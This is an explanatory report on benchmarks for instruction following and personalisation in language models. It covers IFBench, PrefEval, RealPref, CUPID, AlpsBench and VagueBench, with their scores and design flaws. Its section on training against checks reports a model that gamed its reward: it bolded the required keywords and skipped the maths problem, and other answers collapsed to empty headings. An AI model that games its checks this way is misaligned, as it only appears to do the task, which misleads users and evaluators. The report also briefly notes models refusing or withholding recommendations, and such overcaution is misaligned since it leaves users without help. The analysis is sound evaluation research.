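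The IFBench benchmark has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts. Some constraints came from people who use language models, and others were written to cover core skills. Only those that a short program could check were kept. The constraints involve counting, ratios, word choice, sentence structure, formatting and copying text from the prompt. For example, one requires two statements for every question, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The tasks are real user requests from an unreleased part of a chat dataset, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its task.

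Most leading models of the time did badly, though OpenAI's o3 was an exception. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints and could not transfer the skill to other constraints.

One of their training experiments supports this. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test, even though only the numbers in the constraint differed. However, they chose the new constraints partly for their difficulty, so some of the gap between the benchmarks comes from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. To separate the two, a tester would need new constraints that are no harder than the old ones.

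Scores have risen a lot since then. In May, Ai2 (2026), which released IFBench, published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Grok 4.3 with 81.3%. The best Gemini models scored 77% to 78%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and the leading Claude models scored 54.3% to 58.6%. Grok 4.3 now leads the company's own leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

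These rankings differ from rankings of general ability. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the company's overall index despite its low IFBench score. Declan Jackson, who works on its evaluations, told Ai2 that laboratories focus much of their training on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. If so, a high score may reflect deliberate training on this skill. IFBench's constraints have also been public since 2025, so they are less novel now than when the first models were tested.

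A good IFBench score also doesn't carry over fully to conversations. ComplexIF reuses 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types but spreads them over several turns. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both benchmarks, and the models scored only about half as high on ComplexIF.

### When training rewards only the checks

A verifier can also help train a model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the verifier checks each one, and training makes answers like the passing ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with IFEval's constraints and 29 other types of constraint that don't appear in IFBench. They started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

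IFEval accuracy rose from 82.4% for the finished Tülu 3 model to 92.2%, and IFBench accuracy rose from 28.9% to 44.6%. (The paper's introduction gives 45.9% instead of 44.6%, but its results tables list that score for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.) The score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model, fell from 34.5 to 21.3.

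The table compares the starting model with versions trained in two different ways. In the mixed version, an answer that passed the checks got a bonus if a separate model rated its quality highly and a penalty otherwise.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for checks only | Checks and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

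Following a constraint can make an answer worse, which may explain some of the fall. If every word of a summary must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible summary will be worse than an unrestricted one. Pyatkin and colleagues found that a judge who saw the prompts without their constraints preferred the answers from before the training, and this effect could account for some of that preference. But AlpacaEval's requests mostly don't contain such constraints, so the trained model was giving worse answers even without them. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, which suggests it still had most of its knowledge.

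In their example of a bad answer, the prompt contains a mathematics problem about the price of flowers and asks for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, and several keywords, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem. It could have solved the problem and included the keywords, but it had learned that the solution made no difference to its reward.

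The mixed reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but erased most of the gain on IFBench. The quality model rated answers overall and did not separately check whether they performed the task, so a more targeted signal might have preserved more of that gain.

Goldstein and colleagues saw the same thing in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released raised its IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0%, but the median length of its answers on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5. After further training, the median was 18 words, and some answers consisted of empty section headings. When the same model was trained on LIFT's tasks, where the reward also depends on content, its answers did not collapse in this way, but its IFBench score rose only to 27.8%. Anyone who finds a large rise on a program-checked benchmark therefore also needs to measure whether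 the answers still do what the user asked for.

### Changing the prompts slightly

A model that has learned an ability should keep it when the prompt changes a little. Dong and colleagues tested this by writing nine variants of every IFEval prompt. Three variants reword the prompt, three add a further constraint that the verifiers don't check, and three change the task or the original constraint, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

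The largest relative fall was 61.8%, for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that went from 58.0% to 22.2%, a drop of 35.8 percentage points. Zhou and Shbita cite the 61.8% as the effect of reformulating prompts, but it also includes variants with new or altered constraints, and it compares one pass with ten passes in a row. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, went from 95.9% to 78.4%.

Requiring ten passes would lower almost any score. If a model passed each variant 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5's failures were concentrated in fewer groups of prompts than independent failures would be. Rewording alone lowered its score much less. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions 90.4% of the time, and Dong and colleagues say that most models can handle rewording effectively.

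Their results are more troubling for small changes to the constraint itself. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, they varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many of the answers fail. The variants also changed the ranking of models. Gemma-3-27B was 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th when it had to pass all ten versions. Testers who can't run ten versions of every prompt could at least vary the numbers, which takes little effort and shows whether a pass depends on one particular value.

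### What a high score supports

A model with a high score on IFBench usually passes the checks when a prompt contains constraints of the 58 types tested. A developer whose software adds such constraints to every request can use the score to estimate roughly how often the output will have the right form. The score is weaker evidence about other constraints, such as tone or audience. On ComplexIF, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at the program-checked tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 was best at the judged ones. Unless the test also scores the content, a high score doesn't show that the answers are good.

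The test score provides no evidence of how well a model serves users who leave their requirements unstated, because the test scores only requirements written in the prompt. None of the items contains a sign that the user is a 12-year-old, for example, so a model that would spot every such sign and a model that would miss them all can both score 95%.

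## Testing whether a model adapts to a user it has information about

The designer of a personalisation test decides where the evidence about the user comes from, how far it is from the request, and whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own. Each choice affects which abilities the score depends on.

Adapting to a user can require four abilities. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans. The model has to retain the remark (remembering), recognise that it is relevant to the travel question (finding), and suggest something other than jazz clubs (applying). If the user had only mentioned leaving two jazz concerts at the interval, the model would also have to work out that the user probably dislikes jazz (inferring).

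| User information | Finding and remembering | Inferring | Applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the user wrote | Often done by separate software | Working out a style or taste | Writing or choosing as the user would |
| A preference stated earlier | Keeping the remark and noticing that it matters now | Hardly any | Following the preference |
| A preference implied by earlier chats | Harder, because the evidence may not look relevant | Working out the preference | Following the preference |
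| Preferences that vary with the situation | Choosing between chats that point in different directions | Working out which preference holds now | Following that preference |

### Texts the user wrote

LaMP is a 2023 benchmark by Salemi and colleagues. Each item has an input, a profile of the user's past texts or choices, and a target, the text that user wrote or the choice they made. In three of the seven tasks, the model predicts a choice, such as which of two papers a researcher cited. In the other four, it writes a headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a paraphrased tweet. Profiles can be too long for a prompt, so a search program picks the past texts most similar to the input.

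Salemi and colleagues scored the writing tasks with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the target. If a journalist's headline was "Coffee may protect your heart", the answer "Coffee may harm your heart" would share four of its five words and score 0.8 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. The answer "A daily espresso could lower cardiac risk" would score 0, although it is much closer in meaning.

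The results also show why a personalisation test needs more than one baseline. A small model trained to write email subject lines scored 0.379 without a profile. It scored 0.473 with a random email from anybody's profile, 0.486 with a random email by the same user, and 0.586 with that user's most similar email. Nearly half of the total gain therefore required no information about the user, and probably came from seeing an example of the task. Most of the rest came from choosing a similar email, which may match the target email in subject matter as well as style.

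*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended this design to emails, research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Its stated goal is to maximise the similarity between the model's text and the user's own. For a review, the model receives the product description, the user's star rating and a summary of the user's experience. The opinion is therefore already in the input, and the model mainly has to word it as that person would. The profile raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score on reviews only from 0.275 to 0.286. On Reddit posts, it lowered the same model's score on ROUGE-L, which counts words in matching order, from 0.140 to 0.137, but raised its score on METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, from 0.153 to 0.208.

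These writing tasks measure how well a model imitates an author. That is useful when someone wants a draft to send under their own name, but in many requests the user is the reader. A 12-year-old who asks how antibiotics work doesn't want an explanation written the way a 12-year-old writes. Guo and colleagues therefore class LaMP and LongLaMP as tests of mimicking a style, separate from tests of adapting to a user. LaMP's choice tasks come closer to measuring how well a model serves a reader, since predicting which paper a researcher would cite is much like recommending one. On that task the small model scored 51.8% without a profile, barely above chance, and up to 75.4% with one.

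Salemi and Zamani, who helped create LaMP, later studied question answering in *LaMP-QA* (2025) and found that context about the user improved results by up to 39%. But researchers still report scores on the older LaMP tasks. *Less Is Personal* (2026), for example, uses six of the seven and scores the writing tasks with ROUGE. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) objects that such benchmarks give a single overall accuracy, which doesn't separate a user's style from facts about the user.

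### A preference stated many turns earlier

For PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, then expressed each preference in three forms, which gives 3,000 items. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the first implicit form, the user accepts or rejects options that an assistant offers. In the second, the user mentions the preference in one sentence of a longer conversation about something else. Zhao and colleagues chose questions for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference, so a model can't easily pass with its default answer.

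They then separated the preference from the question with unrelated turns from real chats, up to about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even when the preference was explicit, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% within five turns. After about ten turns, or 3,000 tokens, most of the 2024 models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

The next table shows explicit preferences about restaurants, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference. The reminder didn't repeat the preference.

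| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, Gemini could find and apply the preference but rarely did so without a reminder. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped, so Gemini probably could not find the preference by then. OpenAI's o1-preview could still find it at 300 turns but seldom did so without a reminder. All three models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but testers can still use a reminder to check whether a model is unable to find a preference or only fails to use it unprompted.

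The explicit form is close to a test of whether a model remembers an instruction. Turning "I don't like jazz" into "leave out jazz" takes hardly any inference, and the reminder makes the two tests even more alike because it tells the model to use the preference. Without the reminder, the model has to connect a remark about music to a question about travel without being told to, which is an important difference. Researchers dispute whether that is enough to call the test personalisation.

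Zhao and colleagues also had a model judge sort the failures into four types, which helps to show what went wrong:

- The answer breaks the preference and shows no awareness of it, which suggests the model didn't find it.
- The answer acknowledges the preference and then breaks it, which is a failure to apply it.
- The answer follows a preference that the user never expressed.
- The answer gives no useful recommendation, for instance because the model says it doesn't know the user's preferences.

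Without reminders or similar aids, models mostly made the first kind of error. These aids reduced that error but led models to invent preferences more often, and Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer.

### One preference in explicit and implicit form

Guo and colleagues consider even PrefEval's implicit forms nearly explicit. In one of them, the user turns down an option by saying that documentaries don't really interest them. For their own benchmark, RealPref, they invented 100 users with ten preferences each and wrote every preference in four ways. One user prefers dancing at community events to gym workouts:

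| Form | What the user tells the assistant |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | She avoids gym routines because they are monotonous, and much prefers dancing |
| Mention in context | She asks for cheap weekend activities, and a few turns later says that she has never been into gym workouts |
| Stylistic expression | She wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day, and calls salsa nights the highlight of her week |
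| Experience over several sessions | She first asks for help with starting at the gym, and in a later session says that a flash mob dance was more fun than any gym session |

In every case she later asks for ways to stay active in her free time. A gym programme is a common answer, but it is the wrong one for her.

The preference, the question and the scoring stay the same, so the gap between the direct and implied versions doesn't come from an inability to recommend dancing. It comes from having to recognise the evidence and infer the preference from it. A tester can separate these two by running both versions again with only the relevant chats. Suppose that a model passes this many out of 100 items:

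| | Direct statement | Implied by experience | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant chats | 92 | 86 | 6 |
| Full history | 80 | 52 | 28 |

When this model sees the evidence without the full history, it loses 6 points if it has to infer the preference. That loss grows by 22 points with the full history, so the model mostly has trouble finding hints among other material. The 8 failures in the first cell involve neither hints nor a long history, so they are mostly failures to apply a known preference.

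Guo and colleagues ran a check similar to the one in the first row. Given only the relevant conversation and four options, people chose correctly 98% of the time for stylistic hints and 96% for experiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 97.2% and 95.9%. Inferring these preferences is therefore easy when only the relevant conversation is provided, so the low scores with full histories must largely come from models not finding the evidence or not using it.

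Each free-text answer, based on a history of 142,000 tokens, was scored from 1 to 5 for its awareness of the user's preference. A Qwen model with a program that retrieved the five most relevant turns averaged 4.45 for direct statements, 3.89 for stylistic hints and 3.70 for experiences. With Mem0, a system that keeps summarised notes about the user, the same model averaged 4.48, 4.22 and 4.29. The gap between direct statements and experiences shrank from 0.75 to 0.18. But a second model, GPT-5 mini, processed the notes for Mem0 and may have inferred the preferences while doing so. The improvement should therefore be attributed to the whole system rather than to the Qwen model alone.

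The awareness score is flawed for this purpose. An answer gets the lowest mark if it neither mentions nor reflects the user's preference, but it has to mention the preference to get a good mark. A model that recommended salsa nights without mentioning the preference could therefore lose points, even though its answer suited the user. The separate alignment score is based on the content of the answer, so it is better for testers who care more about the result than the acknowledgement.

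A small gap can also mislead. Without retrieval, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did significantly worse on both implied forms than on direct statements, but Llama 3.3 70B and the same Qwen model showed no consistent difference. Guo and colleagues suggest that weaker models rarely used the preferences in any form. Qwen's gap of 0.75 with retrieval fits that explanation, since a gap can appear only if a model uses some of the preferences. A report should therefore give both scores as well as the difference between them.

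PrefEval's results complicate the idea of a single scale from explicit to implicit preferences. Its implicit forms were harder than the explicit one, even with a reminder, but which implicit form was harder varied by model family. Claude and Llama models did worse when the preference came up in passing, while Mistral models did worse when they had to infer it from the options a user accepted or rejected.

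In *AlpsBench*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on real conversations. They asked models to list what each dialogue revealed about the user, then measured recall (the share of the known information that a model found).

| Model | Direct information | Indirect information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.539 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.440 | 0.359 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.553 | 0.003 |
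| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.186 | 0.034 |

GPT-4.1-mini found slightly more of the direct information than DeepSeek-v3.2 but almost none of the indirect information. The two would have scored about the same on a test built only from stated facts. DeepSeek's small gap between direct and indirect information deserves some caution, though, because DeepSeek also judged the answers and drafted the lists of correct information, which people then checked.

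### Preferences that depend on the situation

A preference may apply only in certain circumstances. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to stress classical methods when writing a paper with Dr Chen and computational methods when writing one with Dr Park. The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier sessions and a new request. In every session, a simulated user criticises the assistant's drafts until one satisfies the preference, but doesn't state the preference outright. The new request mentions the circumstance, such as the collaborator, but not the preference.

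Kim and colleagues first asked each model to write down the preference that applied. A model judge split the true and inferred preferences into single requirements and matched them, giving half credit for partial matches. Precision is the share of inferred requirements that were correct, and recall is the share of true requirements that the model inferred. If a preference has three requirements and the model lists four, two of them correct, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%.

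None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the sessions where the same preference applied, its precision rose to 69.6% and its recall to 84.5%. They also examined 50 of the worst inferences from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from the wrong situation in 86% of its inferences. Llama 3.1 405B had done this in 40%, and in another 50% it had drawn only on the request itself or on common sense.

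In a second task, the models wrote a full answer to the request, and a judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it satisfied the preference. The last column below shows an oracle condition, in which the model received the true preference.

| Model | All eight sessions | Only the relevant sessions | True preference given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.76 | 6.12 | 7.36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.93 | 6.96 | 8.84 |
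| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.16 | 8.61 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.68 | 8.95 | 9.66 |

Llama gained about 2.0 points when it no longer had to find the right sessions and a further 1.9 when it no longer had to infer the preference. It was still 1.2 points short of a perfect score, which is roughly what it lost by applying the preference imperfectly. For Mistral 7B, by far the smallest model, applying the preference was the largest of the three problems, at 2.6 points. These splits are approximate because the difference in quality between a judge's scores of 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 8 and 9.

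Across the ten models, scores for inferring and for satisfying preferences correlated at r = 0.764. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend running only the inference task, which is cheaper. That is reasonable for a rough ranking, but with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.94. More capable models would also tend to do better at both tasks even if neither skill depended on the other. Using the inference task alone would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, although DeepSeek-R1 was best at satisfying preferences.

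### Hints that go against stereotype

People mostly use chatbots to get tasks done, and reveal things about themselves along the way. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark around this, with 1,000 invented users and more than 20,000 preferences. A user might ask for help with an email that reveals what they like to eat, then much later ask a question about food that is unrelated to the email. Variants of GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, got 40% to 55% of the questions right (the paper's abstract gives 37% to 48% for frontier models). Guessing would get 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

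Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit the stereotype of someone with the user's background, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against it. A model can guess that a retired fisherman likes seafood without reading his chats, but it has to read them to learn that he dislikes it. The 16-point difference between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical preferences suggests that models passed some tests by guessing from the user's background. A test with only typical preferences would count those guesses as adaptation, so designers should include users with atypical preferences and report their results separately.

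Models also confused the user with other people. They were right about users' own preferences 42.1% of the time. When they had to tell someone else's preference from the user's, for instance after a user pasted in a friend's message, they were right only 17.5% of the time.

A test that requires more inference isn't always better. Guo and colleagues gave each RealPref user three more preferences that never come up in the chats and that a model should deduce from the others. In one example, a woman likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up, and the model is expected to conclude that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters. Models did worse on these items than on the original preferences. But plenty of people with her tastes enjoy blockbusters, so a model that didn't draw this conclusion may have been sensibly cautious.

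### Real conversations or invented ones

All the histories in CUPID, PersonaMem-v2 and RealPref are synthetic, so the designers know what each user wants and can control how strongly the chats hint at it. Xiao and colleagues object that synthetic chats are too uniform and too explicit. Their benchmark, AlpsBench, uses 2,500 long dialogues of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

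Nobody asked the users in the real conversations what they preferred, so a model extracted their likely preferences, and two annotators checked and corrected them. The annotators agreed fairly well, with an overlap of 0.763 out of 1, but they could still have misjudged a user in the same way. GPT-5.2 also wrote the test questions, so only the conversation histories are fully natural.

AlpsBench is useful for comparing the two abilities because it scores both. Its constraint items test whether a model respects a condition the user set in an earlier exchange, such as leaving out certain information. Its preference items test whether the model picks up an implicit preference from the history.

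| Model | Constraints | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Every model scored higher on constraints than on preferences, but the models ranked differently on the two sets. Llama-4 Maverick scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash on constraints but 57 points lower on preferences. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure inference as cleanly as RealPref's matched versions do. But both models answered the same items within each set, so the reversal is still strong evidence that a model can be better than another at one ability and worse at the other.

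### How far the evidence lies from the question

Designers can increase the distance by adding text or by making the evidence less similar to the question. Results differ on how much added text matters. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain when they cut histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000. In RealPref, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell significantly at each step from 2,000 tokens to 142,000. They fell again when Guo and colleagues kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved much of the unrelated chat to the end, putting more of it between the evidence and the question.

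The content of the extra text probably matters as well. Jiang and colleagues removed conversations about coding and mathematics, which a model can easily tell apart from remarks about food. In CUPID, the irrelevant sessions contained other preferences of the same user, sometimes directly opposed to the right one, and removing those sessions raised most models' inference scores by 20 to 30 points. A test padded with unrelated chat may therefore make finding the relevant preference look easier than it is when the user has a long and varied history.

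Similarity between the evidence and the question matters most for systems that search a user's history. Xiao and colleagues had systems pick the relevant note about a user from a growing set of distractors. Accuracy fell to 21% for a standard keyword search and 49% for a search by similarity of meaning, but DeepSeek-v3.2, which read all 1,000 distractors itself, still found the right note 95% of the time. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) tests preferences that don't resemble the evidence for them, and concludes that current personalisation methods favour similar-sounding material. If a test's evidence and questions share a topic, a high score may show only that the search program can match topics.

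### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can often guess the answer from the options. In RealPref's exercise question, the right option, community dancing, stands out because the other three are structured workouts. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the options without any history, and it chose correctly 56.3% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. When they instead asked whether a single option would suit the user, it scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The baseline condition is therefore especially important for multiple-choice tests.

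Even a sound multiple-choice question gives the model a set of options to choose between, whereas in free text the model has to apply the preference without that cue. In PrefEval, at 3,000 tokens and without a reminder, six models picked the right option between 42% and 74% of the time, but most models followed the preference in under 10% of their free-text answers. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.73 across models, methods and lengths, so multiple-choice scores can help to compare set-ups, but they greatly overstate how often a user would get a suitable answer.

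Training on one question format doesn't fully carry over to the other. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on multiple-choice questions, and it did 13.1% worse on free-text questions than a version trained on both formats.

A test with free-text answers needs a rule for scoring answers that contain a question. Under Guo and colleagues' rules, an answer that asks for more information without suggesting anything gets 2 out of 5 for quality. That score is fair when the history already shows what the user wants, but it would penalise the right behaviour in a test where the model has to ask.

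## Testing what a model does when user information is missing

Version (e) of the antibiotics request gives no indication that the user is 12, so a test can't score whether the model followed an instruction or adapted to the user, but it can still score how the model handled the missing information.

### How a model can respond

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to incomplete requests into seven types. A response can attempt an answer, ask one question, ask several, give different answers for different cases, discuss the problem without answering, refuse, or be empty. The list has no separate type for an answer that states its assumption.

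Five types are enough for most tests about users. In the table, a student who can spend $600 has written only "Recommend a laptop".

| Response | Example | What the student has to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "What is your budget?" | Answer the question |
| Guess | Recommends a $1,400 laptop | Notice the problem and ask again |
| State an assumption | "Assuming you can spend about $1,400, I'd buy this one" | Correct the assumption |
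| Hedge | Recommends one laptop at $550 and another at $1,400 | Choose one |
| Refuse | "I can't recommend a laptop without more information" | Work out what to add |

Responses often mix these types, for instance by recommending a laptop and then asking about the budget, so the tester needs a rule for such cases before scoring starts.

The tester can fairly mark the $1,400 recommendation as wrong, because the student can't afford the laptop. But this result doesn't show whether the model can follow a price limit or use information about the student, since it was given neither. The same model might succeed every time if the request said "under $600" or if an earlier chat mentioned a tight budget. The tester would have to run those versions to find out. A correct guess is just as uninformative, since it may only be the model's default.

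### Building a matched pair

A model that asks questions about every request will also ask about an incomplete one. To detect this, a tester needs a matched pair of requests, one complete and the other identical except for a missing detail. The model should answer the complete request straight away and address the missing detail in the other.

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, VagueBench, from 4,930 complete requests by real users. They had models list the goals and details in each request, then deleted some of those goals and details, so they knew exactly what was missing. One complete request is for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto, suitable for business dining, at around $120 per person and ideally with a private room. Its vaguest version is "Palo Alto Japanese food".

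VagueBench usually removes several things at once. Removing a single detail makes the result easier to interpret:

1. Write a complete request and list its details.
2. Remove one detail and reword the rest so that it reads naturally.
3. Check that the remaining text doesn't give the detail away. If the budget is missing from the restaurant request, "business dining" and "private room" still suggest a high one.
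4. Check with people that the missing detail matters.
5. Run both versions several times.

As a human check, Zhang and colleagues showed two graduate students 100 vague requests next to the complete versions and asked whether the missing information in each called for a question. When only the goal was unclear, one student said yes for 98% of the requests and the other for 96%. When most of the details were missing too, both said yes every time.

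The students could see what was missing, which probably made the gaps look more important. The paper includes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" as a request with an unclear goal, but many people who saw only that sentence would write a summary. A stricter check would use two groups. The first would see only the short version and say whether they would ask the user anything. The second would play users with different needs, such as budgets of $30 and $120, and say whether they would accept an answer written for the other user. If they would, the detail doesn't matter enough to test.

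Some details matter more than others, so *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) weights them by importance in a test where an assistant writes a description for an image generator. A model splits a full description into details, gives each a weight from 0 to 1, and writes a yes-or-no check for it, such as "Is the car red?" The procedure removes heavily weighted details more often. The assistant's score is the share of the missing weight it recovers by asking. If the two missing details have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the assistant recovers only the first, it scores 0.8. Because a model assigns the weights, they don't replace the check with people.

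### When prompts leave requirements out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues measured how often default answers meet unstated requirements on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as warning travellers about the weather. The requirements came from existing prompts, from a model's list of possible failures and from mistakes in models' outputs. They kept each requirement that at least one of three people marked as important, so some may matter to few users.

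Each prompt included only ten of a task's 20 requirements. The selection rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Programs and model judges checked the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when a requirement was missing from the prompt. Even so, models often guessed right. Yang and colleagues' figure of 41.1% counts only the cases where the outputs met a missing requirement at least 98% of the time. (A case is one requirement with one model and one prompt, so the share of individual answers that met a missing requirement was higher.)

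Models were much better at guessing format requirements, such as starting with a summary, than conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances. They reached the 98% threshold in 70.7% of cases for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. Requirements that depend on the user are also conditional. For example, an explanation needs simple words only if the reader is a child. Default answers are therefore probably least dependable on the requirements that matter most for personalisation.

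The models' guesses also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. GPT-4o's outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions. A developer who noticed this might think the new version was worse at following instructions, although the prompt never asked for skimmable text. Testers who measure default answers should therefore record the exact model version and repeat the test after every update.

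Stating every requirement fills the gaps in a prompt, but it also caused failures. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, it would meet all 19 in about 5% of its answers. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but accuracy also fell on others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples, for instance, dropped by 81.3%. Newer models may handle long lists better, but a tester who fills every gap in a prompt is still running a hard instruction-following test instead of testing what the model does when information is missing.

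Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. It often dropped requirements the model already met by default. Accuracy rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter.

The models could meet nearly every requirement when it was stated alone (the 98.7% figure), so inability to follow instructions explains few of their wrong guesses when requirements were unstated.

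### How often models ask

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported how seven models responded to VagueBench's 250 test requests. Each request has one version with an unclear goal and another that also lacks most of the details. The table shows how often each model's first response was a question.

| Model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
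| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in 1.6% to 2.0% of the vague cases, whereas the two graduate students thought one was warranted in at least 96%. The students' view of the complete requests may explain some of the difference when only the goal was unclear. It can hardly explain the gap for requests such as "Help me work on this article", which give a model almost no information about what the user wants.

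The table counts every response that isn't a question as an answer, including reasonable ones such as recommending restaurants at two different prices or stating the budget the model had assumed. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored from 0 to 1 how well the final answers matched everything in the complete request. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when the goal was unclear and 0.38 when details were missing too, so its answers fitted the users' needs less well whatever it did instead of asking.

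A model may fail to ask for missing information because it doesn't detect the gap, or it may detect the gap and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested the two possibilities separately. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year. In one condition the models answered the questions, and in the other they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

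Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they had to answer the same questions, none of them asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made them ask even less often, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable.

However, the models detected ambiguity less well than the paper's title suggests. Many labelled too many questions ambiguous, and some recognised fewer than 40% of the unambiguous ones. A model that labelled 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would correctly label about 70% of the ambiguous ones, so accuracy on ambiguous questions has to be read together with accuracy on unambiguous ones. The models are also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Still, their judgements showed at least some ability to detect ambiguity, which had almost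 no effect on their answers. If a model rarely asks for missing information, a tester can run the same two conditions to see whether it fails to detect the gaps or detects them and answers anyway.

### When the details arrive one at a time

In VagueBench, the model gets a missing detail only by asking for it. Laban and colleagues instead studied conversations where the user supplies the details gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems.

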